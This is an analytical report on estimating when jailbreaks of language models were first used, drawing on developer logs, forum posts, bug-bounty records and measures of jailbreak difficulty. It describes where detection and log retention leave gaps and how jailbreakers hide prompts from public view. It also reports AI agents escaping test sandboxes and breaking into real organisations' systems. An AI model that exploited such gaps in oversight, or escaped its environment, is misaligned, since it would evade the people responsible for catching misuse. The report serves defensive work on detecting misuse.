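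Methods that fail on different prompts also work well together. Of the jailbreaks that the regularly retrained classifier missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and replay caught three-quarters of those. Running replay on everything the classifier passed raised the share of jailbreaks found from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%.

### Why the oldest variants are the hardest to find

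Piet and colleagues built their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, to measure how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They simulated about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing ten templates a day, over a ten-month period in 2023, from a set of 76 taken from the archived jailbreak-sharing website. Half the time they favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the other half those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 or so jailbreaks are prompts that people had posted on forums and chat servers.

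One classifier was trained on the first month of data and run unchanged on the following nine. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining almost eliminated this increase, even when the classifier learned from its own past labels without new human ones.

These tests all ran an old detector on newer jailbreaks. A developer searching its logs would run a new detector on older ones, and Piet and colleagues didn't measure how much that would miss. The new detector would probably have similar trouble, because people keep changing a jailbreak as developers block it. The version in use at detection may therefore contain additions and may have lost wording that once mattered. The seeds are also likely to be popular versions, because people report and repost those, and the inventor's first working draft may never have spread.

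The seemingly modest rise to 5.5% is an average over jailbreaks that were mostly popular already. Piet and colleagues treated the day a template reached its highest vote count as the day it first appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. This suits a study of widespread jailbreaks, but it leaves out the period that matters for dating a jailbreak's first use, when a few people were using a template that hadn't yet caught on.

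Classifiers are much worse at catching jailbreaks unlike any in their training data. Piet and colleagues tested theirs on prompts from two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the classifier caught 10% from one attack and 14% from the other, while replay caught 51% and 79%. If the oldest version of a jailbreak looks very different from the latest one, a classifier trained on the latest could miss nearly every early use.

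Replay is therefore worth running on the oldest stored days, ideally against a saved copy of the model and safeguards from that time. Older seeds help too, including archived public posts and jailbreaks of the developer's previous models. Searching backwards and retraining the classifier each week should also help, by analogy with the weekly retraining in the study, but only if the initial classifier is good. In the study, a classifier that started with one week of labelled examples instead of a month and then learned from its own labels reached 97.3% recall at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, against 99.8% with human labels. Having people check hits before they become new seeds is a reasonable precaution.

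### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect search covers only the conversations a developer still has. Anthropic deletes ordinary traffic to its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in a version from November 2026, states that prompts and answers aren't stored at all by default for most models. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. If people first used a jailbreak through one of these services two months before detection, the ordinary logs won't show those first uses.

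Anthropic requires at least 30 days of storage for its most capable models, the versions of Fable and Mythos released since June 2026 and listed in its *Covered Models*. One reason the company gives is that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, are visible only across many requests.

Ordinary logs can reach back to a model's release only when the model is new. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted on Amazon's report on 12 June, so a search of retained traffic that day could have covered all its public use. Anthropic mentions retroactive analysis of misuse among the model's safeguards, but does not report a search for earlier uses of Amazon's technique in its account of the episode.

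Consumer chats can last longer, because users decide when to delete them. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?* The developer may have year-old conversations from some users and nothing from others, and people who misuse a model have good reason to delete theirs. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep copies without identifying details for up to five years. Those copies could help date a prompt but not show who sent it.

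Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer, storing their text for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. But a jailbreak often succeeds because the classifiers don't recognise it, so the flagged set tends to contain clumsier attempts and those that a better classifier caught before the text was deleted. After two years only the score may remain, which shows that something looked suspicious on a certain date but not which jailbreak was used. Anthropic also keeps material submitted with feedback or bug reports for five years, so a user's complaint about a strange answer might preserve an early use.

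Some business customers have an agreement under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers, so a jailbreak used only through their products can leave nothing to search. Anthropic, however, may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under such an agreement. It also doesn't normally offer its most capable models on these terms, though eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for Fable. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across a customer's conversations and returns only a signal about the type of activity. OpenAI could use the signal to date suspicious activity, but it couldn't tell whether two alerts involved the same jailbreak unless the customer shared the text.

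Cloud companies that resell access to a model add another gap, because the reseller may hold the logs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives a 30-day limit for models that require storage, and Amazon doesn't pass the data on to outside model developers. The sharing rule appears to have changed during 2026, since InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers using that model had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. For other models on Bedrock, AWS offers a setting under which it stores and shares nothing.

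Google's cloud service logs all traffic to Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's recent GPT models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on it. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts only when a classifier flags them, for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers who have negotiated a master agreement. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in a support forum answer, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, that Microsoft's cloud retains data from OpenAI's models for up to 30 days and that OpenAI has no access to it. A developer that wants a complete answer may have to ask each reseller to search its own logs before they expire.

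The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no log of what people do with it on their own computers, so evidence of early use has to come from elsewhere. In November 2026 the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV reported that Anna Pham, founder of the non-profit Malbear Labs, had found a jailbroken version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash on a suspicious server while routinely checking an online threat database. Records on the server covered more than 70 sessions over more than two weeks, in which the model helped to break into a European telecoms company and never refused a request. Știrile ProTV didn't say whether the operator ran the model privately or through DeepSeek's service. If it was private, DeepSeek had no way to find those sessions, and their dates are known only because Pham found the server.

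### The chance of missing every early use

A developer that finds no uses before a certain date needs to know how much that result is worth. Let *s* be the share of traffic that it still stores and *r* the recall of its search. A particular use then turns up with probability *s·r*. If there were *n* earlier uses, and the search finds or misses each one independently, then

chance of missing all *n* uses = (1 − *s·r*)ⁿ

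Suppose that the developer stores a random 1% of its traffic and its search has a recall of 0.8. The chance of finding any one use is 0.008. If people used the jailbreak 100 times before the earliest hit, the chance that the search missed all 100 is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Here is the same calculation for other numbers, with the recall still at 0.8:

| Share of traffic stored | 10 earlier uses | 100 earlier uses | 1,000 earlier uses |
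|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.02% | Negligible |
| 50% | 0.6% | Negligible | Negligible |

Improving the search helps little when so little traffic is stored. Perfect recall would lower the 45% chance of missing every use only to 37%, while storing 10% of traffic instead of 1% would lower it to 0.02%. With the original numbers, the first use the search finds will be, on average, the 125th that took place (1 ÷ 0.008). How many days those 125 uses represent depends on how quickly use was growing. If the developer has already deleted the traffic, *s* is zero and the search will miss every use, however many there were.

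The misses aren't independent, so the true chance of missing everything is usually higher than the formula gives. Because people copy jailbreaks, a search that misses one wording will miss every copy of it. Suppose a developer stores all its traffic, and its search has a recall of 0.8 because it recognises four wordings in five and always misses the other one. If all 100 early uses had the same wording, the chance of missing them all is 20%, while the formula gives practically zero.

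Logs can also be missing in clumps. A 1% sample might consist of every conversation from 1% of accounts, rather than 1% of each account's conversations. If five accounts were responsible for the 100 early uses, the developer has only about a 5% chance of having any of those uses in its logs. An agreement not to store a customer's data likewise removes all of that customer's uses. Early use is likely to come from a few people with similar prompts, so clumping matters most in the period the developer is trying to date.

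A developer can allow for this by counting distinct wordings or accounts instead of conversations, depending on which seems to cause the misses. Five accounts with 20 uses each give the developer closer to five chances of detection than a hundred. If the developer doesn't know the number of accounts, it can calculate the result for several plausible numbers and report the range.

### Anthropic's review of its evaluation records

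Developers have published little about searching past records for something they had missed. The most detailed recent example concerns AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests. Nobody had jailbroken the models, and Anthropic was running them without the classifiers it normally uses to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which this could have happened.

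Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude was trying to find hidden information in a simulated network but broke into a real organisation's systems instead. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they weren't. The earliest incidents date to April, so the problem went unnoticed for 84 to 113 days, depending on the exact date. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had detected anything.

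The speed of the search is encouraging, but Anthropic had two advantages that it wouldn't have with a jailbreak. It still had transcripts from April, although ordinary API logs that old would have been deleted long before. It was also looking for a particular behaviour, internet access, which leaves similar traces in a transcript however the task is worded. Anthropic doesn't describe its search tools or estimate their recall, so there may have been more than three incidents, and the first may have happened before April.

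The transcripts had contained the evidence since April. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

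## Dating a jailbreak from public forums, chat servers and code repositories

Public posts can outlast a developer's logs by years, so they are often the only evidence from the months before detection. A post of a working jailbreak, like a log entry, sets only the latest possible date for first use, because its author may have tried the prompt once or used it for weeks before posting it.

This limit holds only if the prompt worked against the model, and many posted prompts don't work. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities, altered each one in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts produced a clear jailbreak. Few of the prompts can have been written for all nine models, so this figure understates how many worked on at least one model, but it is a good reason not to trust a post's claims without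 testing them.

Shen and colleagues found that comments under shared jailbreaks often discuss whether they work. A dated reply reporting success is better evidence than the post alone that the jailbreak worked by then. Without such a reply, the developer can test the prompt on a saved copy of the model from the date of the post. The developer also has to check that the date is real and that the post contained the jailbreak from the start, using methods that differ between platforms.

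### Reddit

Reddit's servers date every post and comment, and users can edit the text but not the date. Reddit marks a post as edited but doesn't show the earlier version, so a jailbreak that someone added in August to a post from May would appear under the May date. Deleting a post removes its text.

Independent copies solve much of this problem if someone made them soon after the posts appeared. Shen and colleagues took their Reddit posts from two outside collections, Pushshift and ArcticShift, rather than from the live site. Such copies matter more now that whole forums can disappear. On 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). That forum had supplied 225 of the jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' dataset. Visitors now see only a notice of the ban, and PiunikaWeb reports that many users moved to Discord, where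 their posts are harder to find.

### Discord and other chat services

Each message on the chat service Discord has an ID number that contains the time of posting, and a link to the message includes that number. An analyst with a saved link can therefore date the message even if the author has since deleted it, but can't recover its text from the link. Discord marks edited messages but, like Reddit, doesn't show the earlier text.

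The greater difficulty is finding the right server. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT, looked through the 20 largest and found six with channels for collecting prompts. A jailbreak shared only on a smaller server would be missing from their data. Web archives usually don't have the messages either, because they are behind a login.

Edited messages cause similar problems on other chat services. According to the design firm ZURB, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, said that an extortionist had planted illegal material by editing an old message in an active chat, so that members wouldn't notice it. ZURB's account is second-hand and the case didn't involve jailbreaks, but someone could backdate a prompt in the same way.

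### GitHub and other code repositories

People also keep jailbreaks in code repositories, which may become a more important source. Check Point Research (2026), the research arm of a security company, reported early in the year that copy-paste jailbreaks were increasingly ineffective. It considered the misuse of project files that redefine an AI agent's behaviour a more significant development, and people normally store such files in repositories.

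Most repositories on GitHub use Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit. Each commit has an author date, for when the change was first made, and a committer date, for when the current version was saved. Both come from the user's computer, and the user can set them to anything. Rewriting an old commit to add a jailbreak usually leaves the author date unchanged, so the prompt appears to be as old as the original commit. After the user uploads the rewritten history, the public page may show no obvious sign of the change.

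Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from its contents and the commits before it, so rewriting a commit changes its hash and those of all later commits. Anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can detect the change by comparing hashes. GitHub's servers record when a repository was created and when comments were posted, so those dates are more reliable than commit dates. A commit date can be accurate even if it is earlier than the public repository, because the author may have worked privately first.

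### Prompt-sharing websites

Operators of prompt-sharing websites choose which date to record for each prompt. AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library, gave each prompt a creation time, but that could be the day somebody copied it from Reddit. FlowGPT, a site where users share prompts, made uploaders choose which model a prompt was for. This helps tie a post to a model, although uploaders chose GPT-3.5 for almost 90% of the jailbreaks there.

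JailbreakChat, a site that only collected jailbreaks, stopped updating after May 2023, so a prompt missing from the site may still have been in use after that.

### Criminal forums

The operators of criminal forums control the dates on them, and outsiders often have to rely on a security company's account of what someone posted and when. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) is one such account, from the security company Cato Networks. A user called Trim joined a Russian-language forum in March 2026 and posted a tutorial on six ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. On 21 June, Trim returned to promote AI Pentest Checker, a tool built on those methods that scans websites for weaknesses.

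Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, but Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the same research, dates it to 31 March. Someone may have swapped the digits. The product followed 100 days after the first date or 82 days after the second, and Maor's phrase "nearly three months" fits the second better. The original forum post would show which date is right. Until someone checks it, 31 March is the safer limit, because the methods were public on the forum by then in either case.

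Trim claimed that his income already depended on the methods, which would mean he was using them before he posted the tutorial. Another forum user confirmed that they worked, but Maor doesn't report testing them. Security companies often can't verify what criminals advertise. Sophos, for example, says its researchers haven't validated the claimed capabilities of the AI tools it found on underground markets in 2026.

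The tutorial limits the date of first use only for the Opus models available in March. The June product runs on Opus 4.8, and if that model came out after the tutorial, the March date can't apply to it. Trim said he had adapted part of the product from a leaked system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so that part was at most 12 days old on 21 June, unless the prompt leaked before the release. Public evidence rarely gives an earliest possible date like this.

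The 82 and 100 days are how long Trim took to turn a tutorial into a product, not discovery lags. Neither account gives the date when Anthropic noticed the methods. Cato published its findings on 21 July, 112 days after 31 March. If Anthropic learned of the methods only then, the lag for any model the methods worked on in March was at least 112 days, but Anthropic may have found them much earlier.

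### Web archives

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages and records the time of each copy. The person who wrote the page can't change that time, so a copy containing the jailbreak is strong evidence that it was public by then. An earlier copy without the jailbreak shows that the text was added between the two copies, though people may have been using the jailbreak before then.

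Archives have lost access to some of the most useful sites. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025) reported that on 11 August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive because AI companies were using it to collect Reddit's content. According to Engadget's *Reddit is restricting its availability to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, the archive can now copy only Reddit's homepage, not its posts or comments. The block began about four months before the ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so the subreddit's posts from those months may survive only in collections such as ArcticShift or in readers' own copies.

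Restrictions on web archiving spread in 2026. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, discusses limits imposed by The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit. By June, more than 340 local news outlets were blocking the archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). News sites matter less than Reddit here, but an archived article can show that a jailbreak was already public. X's terms have forbidden jailbreaking since 15 January 2026, and users who break them could lose their accounts, according to PiunikaWeb, which would probably remove their posts.

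A developer that wants reliable dates should save posts as they appear. Gasmi and colleagues' system checked its sources every hour. A copy made within an hour of posting preserves the original text and shows when it was posted, even if the author later edits or deletes the post.

### Checking one date against another

In the invented case, the public post of 5 June was on Reddit. Suppose the developer also finds the jailbreak in three other places.

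| Record | Date shown | What the developer finds | Date to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post with the exact text | 5 June | The author edited it on 8 June, but a reply from 5 June quotes the prompt | 5 June |
| Discord message with a reworded variant | 28 May | The message ID matches the date, and a reply the same day says that it works | 28 May |
| File in a GitHub repository | 20 April | GitHub created the repository on 12 June | 12 June |
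| Entry on a prompt-sharing website | 26 June | The text is a copy of the Reddit post | 26 June |

The rule is to use the earliest date that the author didn't supply. For the GitHub file this is 12 June, because the April date came from the author's computer. The Discord message shows that the family was circulating privately eight days before the Reddit post. Neither source gives a reliable date earlier than the flagged conversation of 14 May, so the minimum lag is still 47 days.

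The April date is still worth following up, because the author may have written the prompt then and published it later. The developer can search its flagged conversations from around 20 April for the wording in the file. It should also look for older posts by the same people. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, including one Discord user who refined 36 prompts over 250 days. Most accounts won't have such a history, since 632 of the 803 in the study shared a jailbreak only once.

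Time zones can also shift a date by a day. A message posted at 1 a.m. on 14 March in Moscow is dated 13 March in Coordinated Universal Time, so the developer should convert all records to the same time zone before comparing them.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The main historical dataset on when jailbreaks appeared in public is Shen and colleagues' collection of 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which they identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of these, 469 came from Discord, 425 from Reddit, 509 from prompt-sharing websites and two from an existing dataset.

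They call their 131 groups of similar prompts "communities". They scored the similarity of each pair of prompts by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and linked pairs that scored above 0.5. The Louvain clustering algorithm then grouped prompts that had many links to each other and few to the rest.

The earliest date recorded for a community can be later than the first jailbreak posted there. "Do Anything Now" found most of its jailbreaks through users' labels and standard formats for sharing prompts, so it would miss a first draft in an unlabelled post. Its earliest jailbreak from r/ChatGPT, the largest of its three Reddit forums, dates from February 2023, though ChatGPT had been public since 30 November 2022. Either nobody posted a jailbreak there for two months or the method missed the early ones.

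Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites last, an average of 23 days later. The earliest large community began on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Subtracting 23 days from a website's date does not reliably give the original date, because the delay varied greatly and some later communities appeared only on FlowGPT.

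Dating a jailbreak from a single source can be wrong by months. The community labelled "Anarchy" started on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A developer watching only Reddit would have seen it in late August, nearly five months late. The delay may have been deliberate, because users had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected.

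Shen and colleagues also found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest of which had been online for over 240 days. OpenAI may have known about that prompt for much of that time. The prompt also may not have worked throughout, since older prompts usually failed against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

### PrompTrend and the meaning of "first seen"

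Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 prompts between January and May 2025 from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums. Their results list 85 of these (42.9%) as coming from Discord. They also give 42.9% as Discord's share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but they use that term only once and don't define it, so the figure may not show where jailbreaks first appeared.

The breakdown by platform records where their system found each prompt. They merged near-duplicates to get 198 prompts but don't say whether they kept the earliest copy. The breakdown contains no prompts from X, although they monitored it, so either X yielded nothing or they credited its prompts to other platforms. The study covers only public forums in English and didn't track prompts over time, and its example of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical. The 42.9% figure is a reasonable argument for monitoring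 Discord, but it can't date a jailbreak or show where it started.

### Hoarded and posted jailbreaks

The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that some people keep a jailbreak private so they can use it before AI companies fix it. Gasmi and colleagues think that the most sophisticated jailbreaks probably stay in private research or criminal forums. Private jailbreaks don't appear in public datasets, however long people use them, so finding no public post before a certain date is weak evidence that nobody was using the jailbreak.

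Posted jailbreaks are likely to be detected sooner than private ones, because posting lets more people use a prompt, which produces more copies for researchers to find and more traffic for the developer to notice. For example, suppose people first use two jailbreaks on 1 March. One is posted on 1 April, and the developer detects it on 10 April, after 40 days. The other stays private, and the developer takes six months to find it. A study of public posts would include only the 40-day case, so it would underestimate the average time to detection.

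Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on prompts that work and abandon the rest. In their data, about nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these communities lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the larger ones. But obscure prompts can work too, as 16 of the 129 sampled from the smaller communities succeeded more than 95% of the time.

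Cisco Talos, a security research group, notes that AI coding tools such as Claude Code log prompts on the computers that run them. Investigators who obtain an attacker's machine may therefore find uses of a jailbreak that nobody posted online. The dates in those logs normally come from the machine's own clock, so investigators need to check them against the developer's records where these still exist.

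## Reading bug bounty and disclosure records as evidence of dates

When someone reports a jailbreak to the developer, a mail server or bounty platform dates the report on arrival, so the finder can't backdate it. But the finder may have discovered the jailbreak weeks or months earlier, and other people may have been using it before then.

### The dates in a report

A report can have up to five dates, and outsiders seldom see more than one or two of them.

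| Date | Who holds it | How easy it is to get | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | The finder | Usually missing unless the developer asks | First use is no later than this |
| Submitted | The developer or bounty platform | Known to the developer, rarely public | Evidence had reached the developer by then |
| Acknowledged | The developer | May be only an automatic reply | Detection, if a person confirmed the jailbreak |
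| Fixed | The developer | Rarely public to the day | The end of the period when the jailbreak worked |
| Published | The public site | Public | Anyone could copy the method from then on |

If the developer reads and reproduces reports promptly, detection can't come much after submission, but developers don't always do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe a report that Barton-Cooper emailed to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025. It contained screenshots of a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated response. The email shows when the evidence reached the company, but not whether or when anyone there recognised the jailbreak.

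A missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that nobody noticed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid documenting risks in case the documents help someone sue them. That could explain why SpaceXAI didn't reply, but the warning isn't evidence that it does.

A developer may also have received an earlier report through another channel. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one email address for jailbreak reports, and the company's May 2026 bug bounty policy gives another. Anthropic also runs jailbreak programmes on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. To find the first evidence it received, a developer has to search the reports from every channel, including those that staff closed as duplicates or out of scope.

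### CERT/CC's note on a ChatGPT jailbreak

Coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) pass reports of software vulnerabilities to vendors and publish them later. CERT/CC has done this since 1988 and occasionally handles jailbreaks. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025, VU#733789) is a rare public record of a jailbreak that includes the date the developer was notified.

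CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025, which it also lists as the date the jailbreak became public. CERT/CC credits Dave Kuszmar with the report and says OpenAI has mitigated the problem. The note doesn't include the dates when Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak or reported it to CERT/CC, when anyone first used it, or when OpenAI fixed it.

The note still limits when the jailbreak could have been first used and detected. Kuszmar must have found it by 16 December, so it was first used no later than that. OpenAI had mitigated it by 30 January and so must have detected it by then. The public could not have used it before May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The discovery lag could therefore be anything from almost nothing to more than eight months.

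The 45 days between notice and publication began when CERT/CC told OpenAI about the jailbreak, which had already worked for at least one person, so they don't measure the discovery lag. They don't measure the time to a fix either, because coordinators delay publication to give vendors time to act, and OpenAI may have finished the fix well before the note came out.

### What bounty programmes ask for

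Under its March 2026 rules, Anthropic's standing jailbreak bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and can then submit reports at any time. Anthropic gives them free access to a version of its latest model with the same classifiers as the public model, so a success there is good evidence that the jailbreak would have worked on the public model that day. Researchers use accounts tied to their HackerOne identities, which should help the company separate their tests from other people's use.

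Bounties that cover unreleased safeguards need different treatment, because a successful report can predate any possible public use of the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company hadn't yet deployed publicly. If a developer releases such safeguards without fixing the reported problem, the report shows that somebody knew a working method on release day.

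Anthropic's general bug bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days, and pays only the first of several duplicate reports. It asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead, with enough detail to replicate the problem.

After the US government's restriction on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unpaid, anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, and finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Finders can also report the same jailbreak to other developers. Those reports could give an earlier date for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, although a report to one company doesn't prove that the method already worked on another's model.

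OpenAI also runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method, so even a dated complaint may not show which jailbreak the user had seen.

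Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, publishes a scoring formula. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* and *M* are the shares of vendors and models affected, *R* is the share of subjects to which the finder can adapt the jailbreak, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 60% of vendors and 70% of models, can be adapted to two-thirds of subjects and has an average answer quality of 80% scores 6.95. The score does not depend on the jailbreak's age or any earlier use.

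In the published rules for its standing and general bounties, Anthropic doesn't ask when the finder first succeeded, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no such question at OpenAI. Either developer could still ask for the date on a submission form or in a follow-up email. Finders can sometimes give it to the day. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak that its author came across during research on monitoring AI agents, and dates the first success to 9 September 2025. The author began telling developers that month, so at most three weeks passed between the discovery and the first report.

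Non-disclosure agreements keep most of this evidence private. Participants in Anthropic's standing bounty can't discuss even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent, so an outside researcher can't collect submission dates and compare them with public posts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long fixes take. If it also asked finders when their jailbreak first worked, it could publish minimum discovery lags with little extra work.

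### Why reporters differ from people who misuse models

Bug bounties reward particular types of jailbreak. Anthropic's standing programme, for example, rewards new, universal methods that work on biological questions. Someone who wants help with a single fraud doesn't need a jailbreak with any of those qualities and would have no reason to look for one. A lack of bounty reports in April is therefore weak evidence that nobody was using a narrow fraud jailbreak that month. It is stronger evidence that nobody was using a universal biology jailbreak, because paid researchers were looking for those.

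Eligibility rules also exclude some people who have found a jailbreak, and others refuse the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty "very much within my areas of interest" but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. A single comment can't show how common this is. People who stay out may post the jailbreak publicly, keep it to themselves or sell it, and the developer's bounty records will contain nothing from them.

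People who report a jailbreak may wait before doing so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise programmes that open for only one or two months and cover a specific product or type of attack. Someone who finds a jailbreak in May has a financial reason to hold it until a contest opens in June. A programme that is always open and pays only for new jailbreaks encourages prompt reporting, since a finder who waits may lose the reward to somebody else. There seem to be no published figures on how long finders wait in either case.

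In the invented case, the developer opened a bounty contest on 22 June and received a report of the jailbreak on 24 June. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak on 30 June, the date of detection. The submission date alone gives a minimum lag of six days. The developer then asked the finder, who said the jailbreak first worked around 20 May and sent a saved transcript from 22 May.

| Evidence | Date | Minimum lag it supports |
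|---|---|---|
| Submission | 24 June | 6 days |
| Saved transcript | 22 May | 39 days |
| Finder's recollection | About 20 May | About 41 days, if accurate |
| Flagged conversation, already known | 14 May | 47 days |

The transcript's date comes from the finder's own computer. The developer can't check it against that day's ordinary logs, which it deleted on 22 June under its 30-day retention window, two days before the report arrived. If the finder emailed the transcript to a colleague in May, that email would be a good substitute because a mail server would have dated it. The flagged conversation still puts the minimum lag at 47 days, but a developer without one would have added 33 days to its minimum by asking the finder.

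### How hard the jailbreak was to find

If one person found a jailbreak in ten minutes, other people probably found it too, and some of them may have had it for weeks. Earlier users are less likely if a skilled team needed months to find it. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak helps a developer judge how much time to allow for undetected use, but it can't establish a date.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a jailbreak takes *T* hours of searching to find on average, and outsiders together spend *H* hours a day searching. If they search independently and at a constant rate, then

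chance that nobody finds it in *d* days = e^(−*Hd*/*T*)

Measurements of *T* are scarce. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes and the newer one in over seven hours, about 42 times as long. Here is the chance that nobody finds a jailbreak in the first ten days after release, using those two times:

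| Total searching by outsiders | 10 minutes to find | 7 hours to find |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes a day | 0.2% | 87% |
| 1 hour a day | Practically zero | 24% |
| 10 hours a day | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Nobody knows *H*, and a popular model may attract far more than ten hours of searching a day. If so, several people may find even a hard jailbreak within days. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than any single entry.

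Davies called time to break a model a "pretty rough metric". He didn't name the models. His team are specialists, so most people would need longer. The 10-minute figure comes from a public attack that the team already knew, so it measures how long they took to apply a method rather than find one. That makes earlier use more likely, because anyone who knew the attack could have tried it on release day.

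The time also depends on the request and the company. On one model, Davies's team took about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer that has detected a fraud jailbreak shouldn't use the figure for biology.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, measures difficulty in dollars. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested them on four leading models in July 2026. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. After two rounds of screening, they counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains.

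| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert tries | Average cost of a random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $14,200 is a statistical minimum, because that search found nothing. It relies on the rule of three: if none of 1,000 random tries works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The true cost could be much higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this type to find.

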